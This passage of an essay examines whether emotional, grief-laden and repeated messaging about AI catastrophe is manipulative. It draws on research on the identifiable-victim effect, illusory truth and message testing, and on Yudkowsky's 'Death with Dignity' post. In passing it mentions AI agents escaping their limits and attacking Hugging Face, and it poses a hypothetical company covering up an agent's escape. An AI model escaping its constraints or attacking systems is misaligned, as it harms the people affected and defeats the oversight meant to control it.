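Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. Those who then saw the girl gave only $1.36, while the lesson made little difference to people who saw the statistics, who gave $1.26. Small and colleagues argue that there is no correct amount to give, so this result doesn't show that the picture had led the others to give too much. People might instead have been giving too little in response to the statistics. A parent who is moved by Nina's tooth but not by a 10% risk is inconsistent in the same way, and the inconsistency alone doesn't show which reaction is the mistake.

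The effect may be tiny or nonexistent. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found an average correlation of only 0.05, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation and about a third of the average effect of fear appeals. The effect was most reliable in studies that showed a photograph of a single poor child. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed those results, found signs that studies with positive findings were more likely to be published, and estimated the correlation at 0.002.

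Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the Save the Children study in 2024, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, records the attempt as failed. Whether people saw the girl or the statistics explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment and approximately none in the replication, where the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.3%. Another team repeated a related experiment with 1,835 Americans and also found no effect, but it asked them to imagine donating. That might matter, since the 2016 analysis found a clear effect only where people gave real money.

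Better evidence supports a related tendency, compassion fade, in which people help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims received less help. This could be a problem for anyone trying to convey the deaths of eight billion people, and one reason to talk about a single child instead.

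These findings should make both sides less sure that seeing a child's face overrides an audience's judgement. But they don't settle how parents respond to Harris or Yudkowsky, because the donation experiments mostly concerned strangers' children who were already hungry or ill. A parent's fear of losing her own child to a future technology may work quite differently.

### Children as audience and messengers

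The trailer and the article both speak to adults about children, and that alone can raise a question of consent. Yudkowsky's partner could agree to publish her email, but a girl losing her first tooth was too young to decide whether a magazine's readers should know her name and her mother's fear that she would not grow up.

The same words can do more harm when the audience is children. In *The AI:Doc Should Be Required Viewing in Schools*, fitzyhistory hopes that showing the film to pupils would help more people investigate its predictions and work out what is likely true. A class of 16-year-olds could do that, especially as the film also interviews optimists. A nine-year-old who hears that some children may not reach high school will probably think of herself. She can't easily leave the classroom or check the claim, and she may trust it because her teacher chose the film.

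Children can also deliver the message. A ten-year-old at a march might carry a sign that reads "I want to grow up". She surely means it, and she has as much at stake as anyone there. But she probably learned about the danger from the adults who brought her, so her fear adds almost nothing to the evidence for it. A passer-by who thinks the danger is imaginary may also be unwilling to tell her so, though he would readily argue with her mother. If the organisers put her at the front for that reason, they are using her to avoid an argument. A 17-year-old who has read both sides and decided to come is different, because the passer-by can argue with her and she can answer him.

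## Grief, mourning and despair

Some advocates talk about AI as though it had already taken something from them, which is closer to grief than to fear. A frightened person looks for a way to avoid a harm that may still happen, whereas grief is a response to a loss that has happened or that nothing can now prevent.

People can also grieve before a loss, which psychologists call anticipatory grief. The usual example is a family whose father is terminally ill. There is a small chance that his doctors are wrong, but few people would tell his children that their grief is a mistake. So a loss need not be certain for grief to be appropriate, but it must be nearly certain. If a woman awaiting biopsy results has a 20% chance of having a fatal cancer, her husband has good reason to be afraid, but it would be a mistake for him to mourn her, even a fifth as much as he would if she were dying.

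To Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, AI looks like a terminal illness. To a researcher who gives the median answer of 10%, it looks more like waiting for a biopsy result. Mourning, like fear, is appropriate only if the danger is large enough, but it requires a much higher probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could be right to be very frightened and still have no reason to mourn.

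The comparison with illness is also imperfect because the father's children cannot change his prognosis, whereas an AI catastrophe depends partly on decisions people have not yet made. A speaker who mourns humanity at a rally for a pause in AI development treats the outcome as settled while asking her audience to help change it.

Some smaller losses, however, have already happened. A mother who can no longer take it for granted that her daughter will grow old has lost something, even if her daughter lives to 90. Grief for that lost confidence could be proportionate to a 10% risk of catastrophe, but her listeners may not be able to tell whether she is mourning her confidence or her daughter's life.

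### Taking the loss for granted

Suppose one campaigner says, "There is a 20% chance that AI will take our children's future." Another says, "I mourn the future that AI has taken from our children." The first campaigner asserts a risk, and a listener who disagrees can say that 20% is too high. The second asserts only their own grief and presupposes, or takes for granted, that AI has taken the children's future.

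One way to find a sentence's presuppositions is to negate it and see what remains implied. "I do not mourn the future that AI has taken from our children" still implies that AI has taken it. If a speaker says they do mourn that future, a listener who replies "No, you don't" disputes only the speaker's grief. To dispute the loss, the listener has to interrupt the conversation and say that AI has not taken anyone's future, which is awkward to say to someone who is crying.

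Listeners often quietly accept what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can go on, which the philosopher David Lewis called accommodation. When a colleague says she has to pick up her sister from the airport, nobody asks her to prove that she has a sister. She knows whether she has one, so accommodating her is harmless. It is riskier when a speaker assumes the main point in dispute, because listeners may come to accept a 20% risk as a certainty without being asked to.

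If the second campaigner also believes the risk is 20% and chose her wording for this effect, she is manipulating people according to the trickery account, because she is leading them to believe something she thinks is false. She might also be manipulating them according to the covert-influence account, because few listeners notice presuppositions. But many people would hear her sentence as a figure of speech, and it would then mislead them much less.

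### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known piece of mourning about AI is Yudkowsky's post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people want. He called survival "unattainable" and suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

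Most of the post consists of questions from an imaginary reader, who finally asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, before telling the reader to work out what is true. A colleague later explained, with his approval, that only the title and this last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky said he wanted to give people an easy way to retreat from the message. That may have been kind, but it also made it harder to know how seriously to take a claim about everyone's death.

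Despite its title, the post does not tell people to stop trying. Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds earns one point of dignity. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival to just under 2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%. Each doubling earns one point, although the second adds about 17 times as much to humanity's chance of surviving.

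This way of counting lets people who expect to fail still feel that their work matters. It is less useful for deciding how much to sacrifice, since most people care about the chance of survival itself. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, because he said he had worked hardest when that chance looked closer to 50% and was now trying a little less hard.

His main argument for the attitude is that people who need to believe they will succeed assume away each piece of bad news, on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise, and soon they are planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also rejects lying to keep people calm or to raise money, because nobody could then rely on what good people say. In the post, he argues much more for this attitude than for the forecast behind it. He mostly states the forecast as obvious, but he does state it openly instead of presupposing it.

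Many readers objected. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". (In card games, an out is a card that could still save a losing player.) Even a sympathetic summary, *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, says that much of the community thought Yudkowsky's post was bad. The phrase itself is partly to blame, because people usually speak of dying with dignity when a patient has decided to stop fighting an illness, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky recommends.

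It is harder to tell whether the post spread hopelessness. One reader said it had brought them to tears, and another said its message amounted to giving up. A third said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment. Forum commenters are not a representative sample, and people who gave up entirely may have stopped reading the forum.

A different reply, *Success without dignity*, disputes the forecast. It argues that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability would probably change the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible. If that is right, mourning was premature in 2022, however well it motivated people. Harlan (2024) later reported in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI itself had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful in other respects, and that its top priority was now public communication and policy change.

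### Grief as candour

Yudkowsky's defenders can say that he was telling people how things looked to him. If someone believes her children will probably die but talks about AI in the tone of a budget report, she gives a false impression of what she thinks. On this view, she is being honest when she expresses her grief, and it is a mistake to call it a technique.

This is a good defence of a person who would have said the same thing to a friend in private, but a weaker one of a campaign that picks its most tearful member to speak at every rally because donations rise when she speaks. Her grief may be just as real, but the organisers are using it as a fundraising technique.

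A candid speaker can also remove the presupposition. "I am grieving, because I think there is a 95% chance that AI will kill my children" expresses as much sorrow as "I mourn the future AI has taken" and gives listeners a claim to examine. If she thinks the chance is only 20%, she will probably notice while preparing the sentence that "grieving" is the wrong word.

### Despair

Despair goes further than grief, because a person can grieve and still act. A widow may mourn her husband while fighting for compensation from the company that caused his death. A person in despair believes that nothing she does will help, so she has no reason to choose between signing a petition, joining a protest and staying at home. An advocate who causes despair in people who could have helped damages their ability to weigh their options, even if he doesn't mean to.

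Members of an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have argued about how posts about catastrophe should treat readers' emotions. One wanted writers to take care over the emotions they evoke and to tell readers what they could do. Another agreed that despair and resignation were probably the least useful responses, but thought the movement was too wary of anger, which can bring people together against a threat. He admitted that anger can also make people less objective and motivate violence. A third thought that whether a post was true mattered more than how it made readers feel when the two conflicted.

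The third member is right that a writer should not invent a hopeful ending, but most conflicts of this kind are avoidable. A writer who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely can say so and then describe what might improve the remaining 10% chance. Leaving that out makes the picture less accurate as well as more depressing. The rule is harder to follow if the writer believes that nothing readers can do will help, because adding an action anyway would mislead them about the remedy.

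*Consider chilling out in 2028* acknowledges a real concern about AI but suggests that the "desperate tone" of some discussions has another source, and that people are "excited and transfixed by the horror". This may be true of some of them, but someone who really expected to die would sound desperate too, so we can't tell the cause from the tone alone.

### What gloomy messages do

The largest relevant experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group received a "doom and gloom" message that described rising seas as "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and could do a tedious number-searching task, in which each completed page,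 up to eight, paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it seemed to reduce the number of trees they planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. The drop in support is an exception to Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals did not backfire under any conditions they examined.

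One explanation for the drop in tree planting is that the message made individual effort seem futile. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not establish it. They also point out that the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Another intervention supports this second explanation. Participants wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. This raised support for climate policy by 2.6%, the largest gain of any intervention, but it also seemed to reduce tree planting. The letter was hardly a message of despair, so hopelessness probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

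The study does not test mourning either, because its message described possible terrors and did not treat the planet as lost. Its results also do not carry over neatly to AI, because average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, and far fewer people may be so convinced about AI catastrophe. If AI resembles climate change, though, campaigners who judged their gloomiest posts by how often people shared them would think the posts were working, and might not notice that the posts were putting off doubters.

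### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Critics of apocalyptic rhetoric also fear that it will make some people act rashly. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and may think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. One of her examples is the attack on Altman's home in April 2026.

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house at about 4 a.m. on 10 April. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder, according to Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing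 of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco* reports that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that spoke of "our impending extinction" and advocated killing. Altman responded that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

If the allegations are true, the case shows that a person who expects AI to cause extinction can turn to violence and give that belief as his reason, but not that any particular warning gave him the belief or that he would have been peaceful without it. His public defender said the attack happened during a mental health crisis, and his parents said he had recently had one (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case*, 2026). Other facts were still uncertain months later. In June, police were looking for a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb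 Attack*, 2026). In July, a judge had only just set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026).

One case also can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* also describes violence tied directly to anti-AI sentiment as rare. But a tiny risk per listener can matter when the audience is huge. If a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in ten million of them to violence, it would produce ten attackers.

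Yudkowsky considered this problem in 2022. His imaginary reader asks whether it is unwise to speak plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation". He answers that he had tried for years to avoid panicking people, that it had not helped, and that humanity's chances are better if people can discuss the danger openly. He also argues at length against extreme and unethical acts, which he thinks would fail anyway, but a reader who took in only the forecast would miss this argument.

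Even if Abrams is right about the danger of violence, the warnings are not necessarily manipulative, because an honest and careful warning can also drive someone to violence. But advocates who know that a few of their listeners are desperate have a reason to condemn violence clearly whenever they describe the danger from AI, and they can do so without understating how dangerous they think AI is.

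## Slogans and repetition

People tend to judge a statement truer because they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Someone who follows the debate about AI may come across the same warning dozens of times and find it more and more believable, even though she learns nothing new from it after the first few.

### Why familiar statements seem true

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first reported the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sport, the arts and other subjects, and were chosen so that most college students would not know whether they were true. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara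 is the largest marsupial. Only some of the statements appeared in every session. Ratings of these repeated statements rose whether or not they were true, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) points out that even without repetition, people rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. Another theory, compatible with the first, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, so they seem to fit together better.

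Trusting familiar claims is often sensible. Mikell and Powell (2025) argue in *Illusory implications* that if you have heard something before, somebody probably said it, and people mostly try to say true things. Familiarity is a poor guide to truth when an advertiser or campaigner creates it on purpose.

This also casts doubt on some of the experiments. Researchers often begin by asking participants how interesting they find each statement, without mentioning that some are false, so participants might reasonably assume that they are all true. Mikell and Powell made it clear that the statements could be false, and still found an effect in three experiments with 1,020 people. Reading a statement also changed how true people thought its implications were. If this holds for AI, someone who keeps reading that AI is a weapon of mass destruction may become more likely to believe that private companies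 should not own it, even if no one has told them so.

### How strong the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review found that 96% of studies reported a significant effect, which suggested that some failures had gone unpublished. After correcting for this bias, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which they call small.

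Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but each repetition adds less. In one of Hassan and Barber's experiments, 57 people read trivia statements and a week later rated how true statements seemed on a six-point scale. New statements averaged 3.64, those they had seen once 4.26, those they had seen nine times 4.78, and those they had seen 27 times 4.87. The first showing produced half of the total gain, and the last 18 added only 0.09 points.

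Repetition may increase belief in slogans about AI less than it increases belief in trivia. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.17 for news headlines, against 0.41 for standard statements. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) compared conspiracy theories with equally plausible trivia in a sample of 296 Americans. The effect was 0.18 for the conspiracy theories and 0.26 for the trivia, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing a conspiracy theory once before raised its average truth rating from 2.83 to 2.91 out of six.

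Researchers disagree about how far knowledge protects people from believing repeated falsehoods. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) reported that repetition made statements more believable even when participants knew enough to reject them. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the explanation that people rely first on how easily they process a statement and only then on what they know. In its first experiment, with 198 people, repetition raised belief in blatantly false statements by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths. The results fitted a model in which people consult their knowledge first and use other cues only when that fails. In a second experiment, however, giving people a helpful fact before each statement did not shrink the effect of repetition. Knowledge probably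 weakens the effect in some conditions but does not eliminate it.

Repetition also does little to make absurd claims seem true. Lacassagne, Bena and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a perfect square?*, showed participants highly implausible statements five times. On average, participants rated these statements as truer than new ones but still below the midpoint of a 100-point scale, and about half showed no effect or the opposite effect. Seeing the same slogan on five placards is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks AI catastrophe is ridiculous.

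The closest comparison to AI may be climate change, another disputed danger on which people hold firm views. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) studied two small samples of people who accept climate science. Participants saw some sceptical claims for eight seconds each. About 15 minutes later, they rated those claims roughly half a point truer, on a six-point scale, than sceptical claims they had not seen. The effect appeared even among people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate. They still found the scientists' claims more convincing overall. Even so, committed people on both sides of the AI debate may be more open to the other side's slogans than they think.

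None of these experiments measured the effect for claims about AI catastrophe. Ye and colleagues list the materials researchers have used, which range from trivia to political claims and advertisements but do not include AI. The effect probably extends to claims about AI, since it appears with so many kinds of statement, but the results for headlines and climate claims differ too much for anyone to infer its size.

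### Why repetition is not evidence

Suppose Amir thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI company has covered up an escape by one of its agents. A former employee then says that it has. Amir judges that she would be twice as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, so he should double his odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and doubling them gives 2 to 9:

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%.

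She says the same thing in four more interviews. If she would have given those interviews whether she was right or wrong, they tell Amir nothing new, and he should stay at 18%. If he instead treated all five statements as coming from independent witnesses, he would double his odds five times, which multiplies them by 32:

32 / (32 + 9) ≈ 78%.

Amir would have gone from thinking the cover-up unlikely to thinking it probable, on the word of one person. He would make the same mistake if he read the story in five newspapers that had all interviewed her. (Thousands of signatures on one letter raise a similar question about independence.)

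Repeating a statement is further evidence for it only if the speaker is more likely to repeat it when it is true. For example, if the employee repeats her claim under oath, or after reading the company's detailed denial, Amir can reasonably become a little more confident, because someone who was mistaken or lying might have backed down.

The people in Hassan and Barber's experiment were less careless than Amir would be if he counted five independent witnesses, each doubling the odds. Each extra showing of the trivia added less to their belief than the one before. Even so, the ninth showing gave them no information that the first had not.

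### Good reasons to repeat

Repeating a claim can be useful even when it adds no evidence. Some listeners may be hearing it for the first time, such as people on the next street of a march or someone who joined the campaign last week. Others may have forgotten it. A voter who read about the attack on Hugging Face in July may not have it in mind when a candidate asks for her vote in November, and a reminder lets her take into account something she already had good reason to believe.

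A helpful reminder is hard to tell from an attempt to exploit familiarity. According to *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, repetitions raise belief more when they are spread out. Someone trying to remind forgetful people would also spread them out, so the timing doesn't reveal the motive.

A group can also use a slogan to tell people what it wants, which is useful even if everyone has heard the slogan before. The slogan can point to an argument too long for a placard.

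### Compressing an argument or replacing it

A slogan compresses an argument if a listener could work out from it roughly what the reasons are and which of them she disputes. It replaces the argument if it gives her a conclusion, or a feeling about one, without enough to work out the reasons. Financial Express recorded nine slogans at the San Francisco march of 11 July 2026, and they differ a good deal in how much of the reasoning a listener could recover.

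"In a race off a cliff no one wins" is a compressed argument against AI companies' claim that they must keep going because a rival would otherwise get there first. The argument is that getting there first is worthless if it kills the winner too. A sceptic can see at once that the assumption to deny is the cliff. The slogan gives no evidence for the cliff, so it is only half of the case for stopping, but it is a real objection to racing if the cliff exists.

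The slogan "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" comes close to replacing an argument. People already believe that governments should tightly control such weapons, and the slogan extends this belief to AI without showing what the two have in common. The comparison fits the fear that people will misuse AI, but not the fear of agents that nobody controls, since a weapon is something a person uses. A passer-by who saw the slogan on a sign could not tell which of these dangers it referred to.

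"AI is not inevitable" and "It's not too late to regulate" respond to the objection that resistance is pointless. They make sense to people who have heard that objection but give them no reason to reject it. "Pause AI" and "Stop slop" are demands, which cannot be true or false, so the illusory truth effect does not apply to them directly. It may still apply to claims they suggest, such as that a pause is possible.

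Someone who has read a book on AI risk may recall a whole chapter when she sees a slogan, while a neighbour who hasn't may see the same slogan as only an assertion. A campaign that wants its slogans to stand for arguments therefore has to make those arguments easy to find, perhaps with a leaflet or a link on the sign.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes one part of the book's argument well. "Anyone" implies that it makes no difference whether the builder is careful or reckless, American or Chinese, which is why the authors want everyone to stop. The title asserts that everyone would die without explaining why. It does keep the "if", which other warnings often drop.

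Repetition could weaken that advantage. A person who has heard the title many times may find "everyone dies" familiar and forget that it was conditional. No experiment described above tested this. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one conditional from the 1977 statements: in Malaysia, if a man goes to jail for being drunk, his wife goes too. But Hasher and colleagues studied whether people believed the statements, and their summary does not report separate results for conditionals or whether anyone later forgot an "if".

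### Repeating a claim while knowing about the effect

Suppose Leila runs a campaign's social media account. Every Monday she posts the same sentence, saying that AI agents have attacked a real company, to inform new followers and remind older ones. She knows that people tend to find familiar claims truer (the illusory truth effect) and expects repetition to make the sentence more convincing, but that isn't why she repeats it. Her colleague Tom pays to show the sentence nine times to the same 10,000 people because he wants that effect.

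Even Tom may not count as manipulative on the trickery account, since the sentence is true and he has not led anyone to a false belief. He is more likely to count as manipulative on accounts that define manipulation as making people respond to bad reasons. Leila wants people to believe the sentence because the event it describes happened, but Tom wants them to believe it because it is familiar, which is a bad reason to believe anything.

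Merely foreseeing that familiarity will influence readers' beliefs plausibly does not make someone a manipulator. On a strict covert-influence account, both cases could count as manipulation, since few readers notice the influence. But then a teacher who repeats a formula every week until her pupils know it would be manipulating them too. Leila could still be reckless, in Marcia Baron's sense, if she knew of easy ways to reduce the effect but didn't use them. She can also check her motives by asking whether she would keep posting if familiarity had no influence on belief.

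Some obvious remedies do little to reduce the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that warned participants some statements might be false and studies that did not, although Jiang and colleagues read earlier work as showing that warnings reduce the effect. Rewording the sentence probably won't help either, since paraphrases seem to have about the same effect as exact repetition.

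The first time Leila's followers see a claim, she would do better to ask them whether they think it is true. When participants in the studies made this judgment, the later effect of repetition averaged only 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. The protection seems to fade after about two days, so she could not rely on it from one Monday to the next. She could also add something new to each post, such as a link to the investigators' report or an answer to a critic, to give her followers a reason to become more confident. If she has nothing new, she can say that this is the same incident as last week, which should at least discourage them from counting it twice.

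She also has a selfish reason to hold back. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared in the interview up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and they trusted the speaker less.

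If one of Leila's repeated claims turned out to be false, she would need to say so clearly. In the few studies where researchers later told participants which statements had been false, participants believed those statements less than new ones. Simply labelling a statement as false or disputed had no reliable effect.

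## Testing messages for their effect

A campaign can test several versions of a message on samples of people before paying to spread it, then use the one that has the largest effect. Groups that warn about AI have started to do this, partly because the public considers many other issues more important. According to Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to Americans, although it had risen more than any other issue in the past year.

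### How a test works

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. It concerns bias in AI systems, not catastrophe, but the steps would be much the same. Researchers drafted messages and asked an advisory group whether they were accurate and usable. They tried out metaphors on 50 people in one-to-one interviews. One compared AI to an amplifier that turns up any bias in its data, and another to a rigged game. The researchers also had groups of six discuss some of the messages that had done well.

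The main test consisted of three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read a message or to join a control group that read nothing. People who got a message had to keep it on screen for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then answered the same questions, and the researchers converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100. Because assignment was random, if a message's readers scored differently from the control group by more than luck would explain, the message was probably the cause. The researchers could then recommend the messages that raised the scores.

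The FrameWorks Institute measured understanding as well as support for policies. In a pilot with 250 people, it compared five definitions of AI by asking the same nine questions before and after. The two best definitions helped people grasp that AI finds patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as conscious. But someone has to decide which answers show understanding. The questions were meant to cover basic facts and misconceptions, and one was whether AI can develop a consciousness. One of the two best definitions also included the claim that AI has no awareness like ours. A philosopher who thinks AI could one day be conscious would not call that view a misconception. A quiz about AI catastrophe would have the same problem with any question that experts dispute.

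### What advocates have tested

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

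Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't show this, because something has to come last in a ranking even if every message works. They also didn't measure whether any message changed people's opinions or led them to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. Mental health, for example, did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

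Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which people in focus groups turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. In July 2026 the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round in August, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

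Engagious does not give scores or say how many people took part, so it is hard to know what "sizable" means. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign that wanted only those policies would have had little need to make anyone afraid of extinction.

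*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, reaches a compatible result. Fear and credibility mattered most for making people think AI was risky, but persuading them that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace (2024) describes a survey that she and Nathan Young ran partly to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. She found the results very confusing, but more testers should compare how persuasive an argument is with how good it is.

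### Choosing what works

On the indifference account, picking a message because it scored best is close to a textbook case of manipulation, since the tester chooses the wording for its effect rather than to show people reasons. Klenk thinks bad reasoning is often just a side effect that the manipulator accepts because he cares about the result.

Trippenbach and colleagues give advice that is open to this charge. They describe the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They note that the story of a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend using the heuristic, saying that such vivid stories can raise public concern "regardless of how common they may be". An advocate who followed this advice, knowing that parents would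 overestimate the danger, would be manipulating them on the trickery account as well. She could avoid this by saying how rare such cases are, if that is known.

A defender of testing can reply that it is also the best way to find out which true explanation people understand, since experts are bad at guessing what will confuse outsiders. A teacher who tries three explanations of fractions and keeps the one her pupils follow is not manipulating them, but she chooses it by checking whether they can do the sums, not whether they like the explanation.

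Two of the changes that Engagious made show how testing can lead to better or worse reasons. Engagious replaced three executives' opinions with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which is better evidence that agents can escape their limits. It also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which hadn't impressed participants who used AI because they didn't think it had made them dumber. The new claim, "AI is dehumanizing", scored much better. People could check the original claim against their own experience, at least roughly, but the replacement is too vague for that. A tester who looked only at the scores would count both changes as improvements.

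### How much of a winning score comes from good reasons

A simple model shows how selection can favour the wrong messages even if nobody intends it. Call the amount by which a message moves people through good reasons its validity, and the amount by which it moves them in any other way its pull. Pull might come from sad music or from a word too vague to disagree with. Then

score = validity + pull.

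Suppose a campaign writes 20 messages. Across all the messages it might write, validity and pull are unrelated, each averages zero, and each follows a bell curve. Validity has a standard deviation of 1 and pull a standard deviation of 2, so messages differ more in their pull than in their reasons. The standard deviation of the score is then

√(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24.

The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning message therefore scores about

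1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 4.2.

Validity accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores (1 out of 5), so on average it contributes one fifth of the winning score, or about 0.8, and pull contributes the rest. Nearly one time in five, the winner gives people worse reasons than an average message would. Writing more messages raises the winning score, but validity's average share of it stays at one fifth. The best of 100 scores about 5.6, of which validity contributes 1.1.

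The campaign could do better by first having someone discard the ten messages with the worst reasons. It could also quiz test readers on the evidence. Suppose the quiz result equals the message's validity plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average result of each way of choosing among the campaign's 20 messages.

| How the campaign chooses | Score of the chosen message | Part due to validity |
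|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Highest score after discarding the ten least valid | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Highest total of score and quiz result | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Highest quiz result | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Discarding the worst half barely reduces the winning message's persuasive power and improves its validity by about a third. Adding the quiz result to the score helps slightly more. But in both cases, pull still supplies most of the winning score. A campaign that objects to pull in itself would have to remove the sad music before the test, or choose by the quiz alone and accept a much less persuasive message. The quiz also has to cover the evidence, not just the message's content, since people can understand a false message.

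These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the standard deviation of pull were 0.5 instead of 2, validity would account for four fifths of the winning score, and testing would mostly select for good reasons. None of the published tests separated validity from pull, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for messages about AI.

### Whether reasons changed people's minds

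Researchers could separate persuasion from manipulation by varying the quality of an argument while keeping the speaker, tone and length the same. If a weak version moved people as much as a strong one, they were probably responding to something other than the reasons.

Asking people for their reasons is easier than testing messages, but less reliable. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction in 23.4% of the explanations for disagreeing, and said that AI would stay under our control in 8.8%. Answers like these show which reasons people can give, but people often don't know what persuaded them and may come up with a sensible reason afterwards.

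In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

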